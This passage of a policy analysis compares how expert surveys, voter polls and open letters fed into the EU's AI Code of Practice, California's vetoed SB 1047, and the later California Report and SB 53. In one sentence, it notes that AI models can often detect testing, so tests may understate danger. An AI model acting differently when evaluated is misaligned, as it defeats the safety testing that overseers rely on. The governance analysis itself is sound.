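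Industry critics of the second draft objected to how much help outsiders could demand. They argued that engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond what companies normally gave a few selected assessors. They also said the Code should recognise ordinary outside research and bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws).

The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the Code's safeguards were considerably weaker in the third draft than in the first. But it welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment, which it called "a critical mechanism to ensure meaningful scrutiny".

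As the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises it, the final Code still requires qualified independent evaluators to assess a model for systemic risk unless the company has shown that the model is comparably safe to an existing one or can't secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Code's example of such efforts is a public call open for 20 business days. Evaluators should get access to the model's internal workings, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safety measures.

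This is closer to GovAI's statement that labs should commission audits than to the British government's request that companies allow them. It's also more demanding in one respect than the audits in the survey by Uuk and colleagues. The Code's evaluators can look inside a model, while the survey's auditors would have had access to an interface for further training it "or further appropriate technical means". The biggest remaining weakness is probably the exemption for companies that find nobody suitable. If few organisations can do the work, several developers may need the exemption in good faith, and a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny has an incentive to set its requirements for evaluators high.

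The chairs cited feedback, the Act and the shortage of assessors to explain the change between the first and second drafts. They gave no weight to how many experts believed that audits work. The survey would have supported participants who wanted stricter rules, but the companies' main objections were about cost, delay and the supply of assessors, and respondents had to assume that audits would be done well.

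The Code asks for outside testing of models but lets companies review their own safety frameworks. The second draft required a company to check every six months whether its framework was adequate, but its own staff could do this. A positive report from an external auditor was only one of several possible performance indicators, and the chairs removed all such indicators from the third draft. The lack of an external audit requirement helps explain why the Future of Life Institute still found frameworks without independent audits in 2026.

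### The eight priority measures and the final chapter

The table sets the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues singled out beside the Safety and Security chapter by Samwald and colleagues.

| Priority measure in the survey | Final Safety and Security chapter | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits before deployment | Independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risk | Two exemptions |
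| Incident reporting and security information sharing | Companies report serious incidents to the AI Office within set deadlines | The survey also covered near misses and sharing news of security threats |
| Whistleblower protections | Companies tell staff about their policy every year and don't retaliate against those who report systemic risks to the authorities | The survey covered the reporting of concerns more generally |
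| Risk assessments before deployment | Companies complete a full risk assessment and describe it in a report to the AI Office | Little |
| Risk-focused governance structures | Companies assign responsibility for managing, overseeing and checking systemic risk | A chief risk officer or board committee is an example, not a requirement |
| Intolerable risk thresholds | Companies define the risks they will accept and don't proceed if a model exceeds them | In the survey, a third party drew the line |
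| Input and output filtering | Filtering is one of several safety measures a company can choose | Optional |
| External assessment of testing procedures | Evaluators run tests, and the AI Office receives an account of the company's methods | No separate outside review of how the company tests |

Something in the chapter corresponds to each of the eight measures, but this is weak evidence that the drafters followed the experts. Seven of the measures were already in the first draft, which came out on the same day as the survey paper. The chairs first named the eighth, filtering, in the second draft. Two of the measures also have a basis in the Act itself, which requires companies to report serious incidents and extends existing EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Legislators had settled both points before Uuk and colleagues finished their survey.

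The drafters didn't follow the surveyed experts on red lines set by third parties. Between 51% and 78% of the experts, depending on the kind of risk, had agreed that such red lines would be effective. The first draft would have had companies describe when their decisions needed input or authorisation from outsiders such as the AI Office. After feedback, the chairs clarified that companies didn't have to involve outsiders in these decisions, only to be open about whether they did. Giving outsiders the power to stop a release would have created the pre-approval requirement that companies feared.

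The chairs' own reason on filtering was that a fixed list of safety measures could become outdated "or worse, actively counterproductive". They preferred to require companies to reduce risk to an acceptable level by whatever means worked. This approach is sensible for a fast-changing technology, but it limits the use of surveys that rank particular measures. Respondents can judge whether filters work today, but applying a rule about results requires evidence on whether a given company's safeguards have kept risk low enough.

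Similarly, the first draft required companies to have processes for reporting near misses to the AI Office, while the second only encouraged this. The chairs explained that the first draft had been inconsistent, because one passage mentioned near misses and another didn't. Almost all of GovAI's respondents had agreed that labs should report accidents and near misses, and incident reporting had the strongest support in the later survey. If the drafters had been using either survey as a guide, they could easily have followed it here.

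The Ada Lovelace Institute gave a simpler account of the Code's origins, observing that the third draft largely drew on companies' existing safety practices and on obligations they had already accepted under international agreements. The first draft's list of sources supports this account. So does GovAI's four-step model of how company practice becomes law, although in this case experts appointed by the AI Office carried out much of the last step.

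### Objections to the list of risks

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, argued during the drafting that the systemic risks on the chairs' list lacked scientific consensus. The objection has some force. In the first draft, the chairs listed loss of control and the automation of AI research alongside cyberattacks and discrimination, and asked participants what the criteria for a systemic risk should be. This suggests they had chosen the risks before fully working out their reasons. Hugging Face, which supports small developers and open models, also has reason to worry about the cost of testing for unproven risks.

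The chairs came closest to replying in the second draft, where they set out their criteria. Some come from the Act's definition, and others concern the nature of the harm, such as whether it would spread quickly or be irreversible. The practical criteria were whether international frameworks recognised the risk, whether developers could assess it, and whether researchers or companies had shown that this was possible. The chairs also merged the automation of AI research into a category they renamed "loss of human oversight".

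These criteria partly address the objection, because they show that governments and appointed experts had taken a risk seriously and that somebody could test for it. They don't show how many researchers think the risk is real, and the chairs didn't claim a consensus. Including such risks as a precaution doesn't require one, since a developer can reasonably check for a disputed danger if the check is affordable and the harm would be permanent.

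The expert surveys couldn't have settled the dispute over the list of risks. Uuk and colleagues asked experts whether measures would reduce certain risks, which presupposes that the risks exist, and loss of control was not among them. AI Impacts asked thousands of researchers about extinction, but they disagreed widely and their answers changed with the wording of the question. Opponents of the list could have cited those results as easily as supporters.

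A second group objected that the list had become too short. The second draft required every company to assess five risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of further risks for companies to consider. The four that remained compulsory were those in the final Code: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. In March 2025 several politicians who had negotiated the Act, including members of the European Parliament from different parties, complained in a letter to the Commission. They argued that the legislators had meant companies to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and that the drafters had no authority to make this voluntary.

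WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video and technology to defend human rights, similarly objected in its statement *EU AI Act* (2025) that the third draft's changes to transparency, risk assessment and copyright undermined fundamental rights.

The negotiators had the stronger argument about the Act's wording on harm, since the definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights and recital 110 mentions discrimination. The drafters could cite another part of the same definition, which limits systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced models. Using even a weak model to sort job applications can lead to discrimination, and the Act has separate rules for such uses. But a model that very many companies build on could spread the same bias to all of them because of its reach, which the definition also mentions.

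The final text partly addressed the complaint. Companies must still assess the four named risks, and must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. If a company judges one of these to be systemic, it must treat it as such. This protection is weaker than putting a risk on the compulsory list, because the company decides whether the risk is systemic.

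The critics could have cited the survey by Uuk and colleagues, in which most respondents agreed that measures such as audits and risk assessments would reduce both harmful discrimination and harm to democratic processes. One of the chairs' criteria for listing a risk was whether developers could do something about it, and the critics could have used the survey to show that experts thought this was true of discrimination.

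### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission didn't enforce them for the first year. It promised not to penalise companies that had signed the Code but hadn't yet fully implemented it. Most of the leading Western developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

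The first year ended on 2 August 2026. From that date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can demand information, gain access to models and order recalls. It can also impose fines, which the Act caps at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

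These powers make the requirement for external evaluation more serious, though the Code remains voluntary. A company that signed it and releases a new model without outside evaluators must now be able to show that one of the exemptions applies. Companies that didn't sign have to satisfy the Act in some other way, and can argue that recital 114 lets them choose internal testing. The Act still allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if it needs to investigate a systemic risk or lacks the information to judge whether a company is complying.

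The Act also sets up a permanent scientific panel, whose members the Commission selects. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, and the Commission can then investigate. Because the EU can ask this panel for expert judgement, it has less need of surveys by outside groups.

The Code's text has not changed with enforcement. The European Commission says the AI Office will review it at least every two years and may propose updates in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the rules. The first review is therefore due by the summer of 2027. By then the office should know how often companies have relied on the exemption for those that can't find an evaluator.

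## California's SB 1047 in 2024

In the months before experts began drafting the EU's Code of Practice, California's legislators debated a bill that would have written several of the same measures into law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, larger than any known at the time. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, and assess before release whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding mandatory third-party audits from 2028.

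Three organisations sponsored the bill, which in California means that they helped to develop it and campaigned for it. They were Economic Security California Action; Encode Justice, a youth group; and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk. *SB 1047 our side of the story*, an Astral Codex Ten post in favour of the bill, credited the three with much of its detail. The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

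### Expert opinion in the committee analyses

Staff of two committees wrote long analyses of the bill while its contents were still changing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) was for a hearing on 2 April, and the Assembly privacy committee's analysis was for a hearing on 18 June. Neither cites a poll of voters or a survey of experts, whether a specialist survey like GovAI's or a researcher survey like the one by AI Impacts. This finding covers only these two analyses. Other committees, including Assembly Judiciary and Assembly Appropriations, also considered the bill.

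Staff did appeal to expert opinion, and often. The table lists where.

| Appeal to expert opinion | Senate Judiciary, April | Assembly privacy committee, June |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed experts who "have raised alarms" about catastrophes | In the summary, without a source | Absent |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Summarised | Repeated |
| Letter calling for a pause in AI training, March 2023 | Quoted at length, with three signatories named | Repeated |
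| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | Quoted in full, with six signatories named | Repeated |
| A report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Quoted on the need to regulate before harm occurs | Repeated |
| Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate | Quoted on OpenAI's safety testing | Absent |
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on the bill itself | Quoted in reply to an opponent | Absent |
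| Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford | Quoted on universities' lack of resources | Absent |
| METR, and scientists from the US and China | In a co-sponsor's letter | Absent |
| "A Right to Warn", a letter from AI company employees, June 2024 | Not yet published | Quoted at the start |

The Assembly staff copied most of their background from the Senate analysis, which they credited, so the Senate staff's choices reached two committees.

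The Asilomar principles had special standing in Sacramento because the Legislature had endorsed them in a 2018 resolution. Senate staff emphasised the principle that AI's risks may be "catastrophic or existential". A member who doubted outside scientists' warnings could be reminded that the state had already accepted such warnings in general terms.

The pause letter was a less natural choice, since SB 1047 would not have imposed a pause. Staff quoted the letter's call for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They left out its call for safety protocols audited by independent outside experts, which is much closer to the bill. Of the three signatories they named, Stuart Russell is an AI researcher, while Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak are known as businessmen.

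The Assembly committee met sixteen days after the date its staff gave for the open letter "A Right to Warn". Staff opened their analysis with three paragraphs of the letter and attributed it to current and former OpenAI employees, although the signatories had described themselves as coming from "frontier AI companies". They didn't say how many people had signed. At the end of their summary, they used the letter's phrase about a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction" to describe the danger that the bill addressed.

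Legislative staff used all these letters to show that the danger was real. To assess whether the bill's measures were reasonable, they relied on what companies had already agreed to do. Senate staff listed the companies' July 2023 commitments to the White House and quoted Altman on the importance of external testing. Assembly staff wrote that the required risk assessments resembled procedures that developers "already claim to implement".

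GovAI's survey would have been relevant here because it measured support for particular safety practices. But a company's own promise was more useful to staff, because a developer can dismiss the opinion of 51 specialists but can't easily call a duty unworkable after promising the President to do the same thing.

To estimate how much additional training might make a safe model dangerous, Assembly staff cited a social media post with leaked details of GPT-4, and they warned that these details might not be reliable. High standards for evidence therefore don't explain why the survey is missing.

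### A legal test of expert agreement

The March 2024 version of the bill required developers to follow "covered guidance", which included practices "commonly or generally recognized by relevant experts in academia or the nonprofit sector". This resembles the rule about "the majority of AI safety researchers" that appeared nine months later in the second draft of the EU's Code.

Under such a rule, a specialist survey could have had legal force. A prosecutor might have used GovAI's figures to argue that a developer had neglected a practice experts commonly recognised. The defence would then have pointed out that about half of GovAI's respondents worked at AI labs, while the rule counted only academics and people in the non-profit sector.

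A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that it was unclear what would qualify as guidance, and Senate staff agreed that the language was "arguably overly vague". The reference to academic and non-profit experts had been removed by 5 June. The Assembly committee proposed removing the whole category and instead requiring developers to consider guidance from a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and from other reputable standard-setting organisations.

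### How the audit requirement got into the bill

The March version required developers to conduct audits "as appropriate", including through third parties. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, wrote to the Senate committee that this was too weak. It said big technology companies should not be "grading their own homework" and recommended that either the Frontier Model Division or certified third parties audit compliance. Senate staff quoted the letter and added that relying on independent audits "may be critical" because the technology was so complex. In June the Assembly committee made third-party audits mandatory.

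The trail runs from a campaign group's letter to a staff recommendation and then to an amendment, and is much clearer than any between a survey and a law in Britain or the EU. But it isn't proof, because Assembly staff gave no source for their amendment, and the bill's March version had already included an accreditation scheme for auditors.

A year earlier, GovAI researchers had made the same argument about companies' interests to the US government and cited the 98% figure in a footnote. In the passage that Senate staff quoted, the institute made the argument without citing anyone. The image of companies marking their own homework was probably more persuasive to a busy legislator than the percentage would have been.

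The audit requirement kept changing. Under the June amendments, a developer needed an accredited auditor's certificate before it could use or release a model. Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* describes a later version that would have required developers to hire a third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2026 to check their compliance with the bill. In that version, audits would have begun two years earlier and would no longer have been a condition of release. Wiener also dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have accredited the auditors, according to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*. He told KQED that he made the August amendments largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and the governor.

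### A researcher survey in the senator's press releases

Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in the press release that launched the bill, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, that 70% of AI researchers in "one recent survey" wanted safety to have a higher priority in research. It also wrote that 73% had expressed "substantial" or "extreme" concern that AI would fall into the hands of dangerous groups.

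Wiener's staff didn't name the survey, but it was almost certainly the one AI Impacts had published a month earlier, which has the same 70% figure. The 73% figure fits too, though AI Impacts had asked about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. The staff left out the survey's more optimistic answers.

The office used both figures again in its releases on the Senate's final approval, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, and on the veto, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. By then the survey it called "recent" was nearly a year old. In its release on the Assembly vote, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, the office left out the survey and relied on Hinton and Bengio instead.

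These are advocacy citations, and only the first two could have influenced the bill's fate. All of them refer to a survey of AI researchers rather than safety specialists. None of the four releases mentions GovAI's survey, although the bill included audits and that survey's finding of 98% support for them was a more direct argument than anything AI Impacts had asked about.

### Polls of voters

The figures that campaigners used most came from polls of voters. Supporters cited a California survey by the polling firm David Binder Research and a national one, YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), commissioned by a co-sponsor's national organisation. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, ran at least three more, published as *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes* and *2.5x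 More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| Pollster | Date in 2024 | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | Before September | Likely California voters | 77% for, rising to 82% after more information |
| AI Policy Institute | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | 59% for, 20% against |
| AI Policy Institute | August | California voters | 65% for, 25% against |
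| YouGov | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters across the US | 80% wanted the governor to sign |
| AI Policy Institute, with a critic of the bill | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% for, 25% against |

In the July poll, AIPI told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models if they hadn't taken appropriate precautions. It then told them that supporters feared future models would help people carry out cyberattacks and build biological weapons. It said opponents expected the bill to harm innovation, drive companies out of the state and hit small and open-source developers hardest, and that they accused supporters of "fear mongering".

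The question gave both sides about the same space, but the supporters' side had the vivid examples, and the accusation of fear mongering may have put some people off the opponents. AIPI also left out the bill's more bureaucratic duties, such as sending yearly certifications to a state body.

Later answers in the same poll suggest that many people had no firm opinion. Only 47% thought their representatives should vote for the bill, 15% thought they should vote against it, and 38% weren't sure. *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, led with the 59% and called the support "broad and overwhelming". It also reported that 64% of respondents in the tech industry supported the bill. Wiener's office made a similar claim about tech workers. This made voters sound a little like experts, but someone who works in technology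 may know nothing about frontier AI.

Critics objected to the wording of these polls, so in September AIPI wrote a new one with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of the bill. Their description mentioned audits, certification, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general, and it included the argument that the bill would harm open-source AI. Support was 62%, slightly higher than in July, and opposition had risen five points. This poll is the best evidence that most Californians who heard a fair summary of the bill supported it.

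The polling is much weaker evidence about audits. In July, AIPI asked about eight parts of the bill separately and found support ranging from 53% to 74%, but third-party audits weren't among them. In September, audits appeared only in the list of requirements.

Industry opponents had their own polling, and in August the journalist Garrison Lovely accused them in The American Prospect of using a "push poll", a poll worded to change people's opinions rather than measure them. He also calculated that AI companies, AI investors and software companies from groups opposed to the bill had given $4.2 million to three members of Congress who opposed it, including Zoe Lofgren, counting only the members' largest career contributors.

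### The industry's economic forecast

Opponents' main economic evidence was Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills*, a short report dated 12 August 2024 and hosted on the California Chamber of Commerce's website. The consultants concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or leave the state. They also wrote that the potential loss was difficult to quantify because the industry was so young.

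Most of the consultants' figures describe the size of the industry, which nobody disputed. They cited a McKinsey survey in which 72% of organisations had adopted AI, up from 55% a year before, and a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could raise annual global output by 7% over ten years. SB 1047 wouldn't have covered a business that uses AI to answer customers' emails. The consultants didn't report asking any developer whether it would move, so their central prediction rests on their reading of the bill. For that reading, they drew heavily on a question-and-answer page by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

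The consultants were also careless with some of the numbers. To estimate the income tax revenue at risk, they used an official category that covers research and development across the physical sciences, engineering and life sciences, with 111,259 workers in California. They described a rise in capital gains tax revenue from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as an increase of 32%, when it is 132%.

The report cited *Forbes*'s count of 32 Californian companies among the 50 most promising privately held AI companies. The bill's sponsors used the same count to argue that California should lead on safety. In his veto message, the governor changed it to "32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies", which is a different claim, since a list of privately held companies leaves out Google and Meta.

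### Experts on both sides

In April the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, wrote that the bill forced developers to prepare for nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality". Senate staff replied that leading academics and industry figures had publicly said the opposite, and quoted Hinton and Bengio in favour of the bill. This was a good answer to the claim that the risks were imaginary, but it didn't show that most experts supported the bill, and by August some eminent researchers had opposed it.

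On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, told the governor and legislative leaders that the bill was "the bare minimum" for effective regulation. Two days later, CalChamber (2024), which opposed the bill, pointed its members to a critical *Fortune* article by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and to a letter from AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford. In April, Senate staff had quoted Li on universities' shortage of computing power, which the bill would have addressed by creating a public computing cluster.

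Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* noted that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, also criticised the bill. LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, who both supported the bill. Wiener's office regularly described Hinton and Bengio as the most cited AI researchers of all time. Citations indicate how much a scientist has influenced machine learning, but they're poor evidence about how companies will react to a liability rule.

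Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks of the technology" when it should have regulated concrete harms from uses of AI. This is partly a disagreement about law, since someone could share Hinton's fears about future AI and still agree with Ng that rules should apply to uses, not models.

LeCun and Ng had financial interests in the debate, since LeCun worked for a company that the bill would have regulated and Ng ran an investment fund for AI start-ups. Yet at least 120 employees of frontier AI companies had backed the bill, though their employers might have been expected to oppose it. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Wiener compared the quarrel to that of the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*.

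Opponents then copied the supporters' methods. They published an open letter, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, whose list of signatories grew over time. Eight industry groups and think tanks also sent the governor a letter, which the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* reproduces. One of the letter's four footnotes links to an analysis by the Context Fund, one of the eight senders.

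### Why sponsors preferred names to percentages

The sponsors needed support for SB 1047 itself, but nobody had surveyed specialists about it, and GovAI's respondents had judged company practices, not a statute. Unlike an anonymous survey respondent, a professor can read a bill, write to the governor about it within days and argue for it in public. Bengio also published an article in *Fortune* on the day of the Senate's final vote, and after the veto the sponsors offered journalists interviews with him, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig.

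Citing famous scientists also helped the sponsors answer opponents who called the risks science fiction, since two who took the risks seriously were enough to rebut that. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told KQED that "a lot of really eminent scientists" were worried. To show that most scientists were worried, he would have needed a survey, and he would have had to defend its sample and wording.

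In the September poll, AIPI and Ball told voters that the bill's supporters included Hinton, Bengio, Musk and a large trade union, and that its opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the mayor of San Francisco and many academics. Asked which side they agreed with, 48% chose the supporters and 33% the critics, a gap of 15 points, compared with 37 points on the earlier question about support. The questions differ, so the names may not account for the whole change, but they evidently didn't settle the matter for voters.

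A letter also doesn't show how many people declined to sign it. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the bill's sponsors Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, reports more than 70 academic supporters but not how many academics the sponsors had asked. The same sentence lists "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition, alongside unions and Hollywood artists, although those voters had only answered a poll question.

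Signatories must also accept or reject a text as a whole. The four professors endorsed all of SB 1047, including the duties to report to the state. GovAI's respondents could judge such measures separately, and were less supportive of notifying a state body than of audits. A legislator could have used that difference to decide which parts of the bill to give up in a compromise. Sponsors trying to pass the whole bill had little reason to publicise that difference.

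### The governor's demand for evidence

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He objected mainly that the bill regulated models by size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, while a large model would face strict standards even when people used it for basic tasks. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had made a similar point about small models in April.

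Newsom refused to accept a solution that was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and wrote that any California law must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He didn't define a trajectory analysis, but the phrase seems to mean measuring what models can do and how fast that is changing, so that officials could work out when a danger might arise.

None of the expert opinion in the debate was evidence of that kind. The letters' signatories expressed concern, GovAI's respondents gave opinions on company practice, and AI Impacts' forecasts depended too much on the wording of the questions to provide a firm empirical basis. Newsom's message also cites no study of the dangers of small models, so he didn't meet the standard he set for the Legislature.

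Wiener replied that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill and that it was absurd to suggest it lacked an empirical basis. He answered a request for evidence by citing credentials. This had worked well against opponents who called the risks imaginary, but it didn't address the governor's question about how capable models were becoming. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported Newsom's statement that he too was working with prominent researchers, including Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill, on the analysis.

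## California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and later state bills

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked three scholars to help California find a better way to regulate frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill but offered principles for lawmakers, summed up as "trust but verify".

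Three weeks later Senator Wiener rewrote SB 53, which had been a modest bill on whistleblowers and public computing, to put the group's recommendations into law. The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act also used the group's report, so lawmakers in both states got much of their expert opinion from appointed panels.

### Who wrote the California Report

Newsom chose the three leaders, and they recruited scholars from their own institutions. Of the 23 named contributors, 14 were at Stanford, five at Berkeley and four at the Carnegie Endowment. None listed an AI company as an affiliation, whereas about half of GovAI's respondents in 2023 had worked at AI labs. The group had fewer commercial ties than GovAI's sample, but it drew on far fewer institutions.

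The draft's 24 reviewers were a more varied group. They included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, as well as the sceptical computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and several law professors.

Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, had co-written the 2024 survey of 76 experts on systemic-risk measures, and Markus Anderljung, one of its reviewers, was among the seven researchers who ran GovAI's survey. Yet the report's 145 references include neither of these surveys, nor AI Impacts' survey of thousands of AI researchers.

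The group must have known about the survey, because its lead writer had co-written it. Its members may have thought that opinion surveys did not meet the governor's demand for "empirical evidence and science". They defined evidence broadly, to include historical cases, simulations and reasoning from theory, and pointed out that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. But they did not discuss whether surveys of expert opinion count as evidence.

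They did cite two open letters in support of specific recommendations. They used a letter in which more than 350 "leading AI researchers and advocates" asked companies to protect independent researchers who test their models to support legal protection for outside testers. They used "A Right to Warn", the letter from AI company employees that Assembly staff had quoted in 2024, to support protection for whistleblowers. The section on outside assessment could also have cited GovAI's figures on audits, which were at least as relevant.

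### The surveys in the report

The report by Bommasani and colleagues used a public poll to describe opinion on AI. In 2023 the Carnegie Endowment asked 1,500 Californians how they felt about generative AI, and 31% were worried, 27% optimistic, 17% pessimistic and 11% excited. Ian Klaus, one of the poll's researchers, was also in the group that wrote the report.

The report describes worried and pessimistic people as "slightly more" numerous, although they led by 48% to 38%. The group concluded that careful policy could reassure worried people while delivering the benefits. That is a reasonable use of a poll, but the poll doesn't show which policies would work.

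The group also cited a 1984 poll as evidence that the public can be wrong about a safety measure. In that poll, 65% of Americans opposed laws requiring them to wear seat belts, which are now uncontroversial. Campaigners who cite 77% support for a bill presumably don't want legislators to discount that figure for the same reason.

More than 60 individuals and organisations also commented on the draft. Academics, companies and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of the comments. The feedback form asked people where they saw "challenges in reaching scientific consensus", a good question for a survey of experts, but the group summarised the answers without counting them. Many comments stressed that the thresholds deciding which developers a law covers should change over time. The group described this as "consensus", but it was agreement only among people who had chosen to comment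 and to mention the subject.

### Disagreement without numbers

Bommasani and colleagues took most of their account of AI's risks from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led. They praised it for recording where experts disagree as well as where they agree. Bommasani and three other contributors to the California Report also helped write the international report, and Bengio reviewed the California draft. Legislators who saw the same conclusion in both reports could easily have overestimated how many separate groups had reached it.

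The California group wrote in its introduction that experts "disagree on the probability" of severe and possibly irreversible harm from powerful AI. It then used the international report to sort risks by the strength of the evidence.

| Evidence of harm | Risks |
|---|---|
| Clear and established | Scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable answers, privacy violations |
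| Unclear but growing | Large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, loss of control |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly about hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Legislators had to rely more on expert judgement to regulate these dangers than they would have for a law against scams.

The group explained why experts disagree about the second row. The evidence is incomplete, so one expert may doubt that a model can really reason about science, while another accepts that it can but doubts that this would help anyone build a weapon. Some therefore think the dangers are decades away, while others think AI could harm society as a whole within months.

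A survey can hide these differences. Two respondents who both put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% may have different reasons, and a new test result might change one person's mind but not the other's. The reasons are more useful than the average to a legislator deciding what evidence to ask companies for. The group recommended rules that would produce such evidence, including public reporting by companies, access for outside researchers and reports of harmful incidents.

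But "some" and "others" could mean an even split in the field or nearly everyone against a handful of dissenters, and a legislator would reasonably treat those situations differently. Nobody can examine how the panel arrived at "some", whereas the AI Impacts survey gives at least a rough idea of the split and lets readers check how much its figures depend on the wording of its questions.

Without numbers, it is also hard to track opinion over time. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown in the three months between their draft and final versions, but they had no measure of whether the sceptics had changed their views in response. A survey that asked a comparable sample the same question each year could detect such a change.

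The panel did not indicate how much support each of its recommendations had among specialists. It presented its principles as a package that it thought would work well together. Legislators rarely pass a whole package, and the votes on SB 53 depended partly on which pieces to drop.

### The governor's demand for measurement

Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. The California group answered with a section on changes since the veto, which draws heavily on companies' own safety tests:

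- OpenAI reported in February 2025 that one of its systems posed a medium level of risk for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy.
- Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early warning threshold for cyberattacks.
- Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.
- In a separate test of practical virology knowledge, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists.

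These results are closer to what Newsom had asked for than anything in the SB 1047 debate, because they measure what models can do and later testers can repeat the tests. But most come from the companies that built the models, and the group argued that outsiders should check such claims. It also noted that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so the tests may understate the danger.

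### What the group meant by a third party

The section on outside assessment makes the strongest case for independent scrutiny in any of the official American papers. Bommasani and colleagues argued that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their models. They distinguished between testing by the company itself, by contractors working for it, and by third parties with no commercial or contractual tie to it. The advantages of third parties, they argued, are that there are thousands of them, their backgrounds are more varied, and they are independent.

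Under this definition, many audits would not count as third-party assessment, because the developer hires and pays the auditor. The group mainly wanted to protect researchers who test models on their own initiative. Companies' terms of service often forbid this, so researchers who find flaws risk losing access or being sued. The group proposed a "safe harbor", similar to the legal protection security researchers have, and better ways to report findings.

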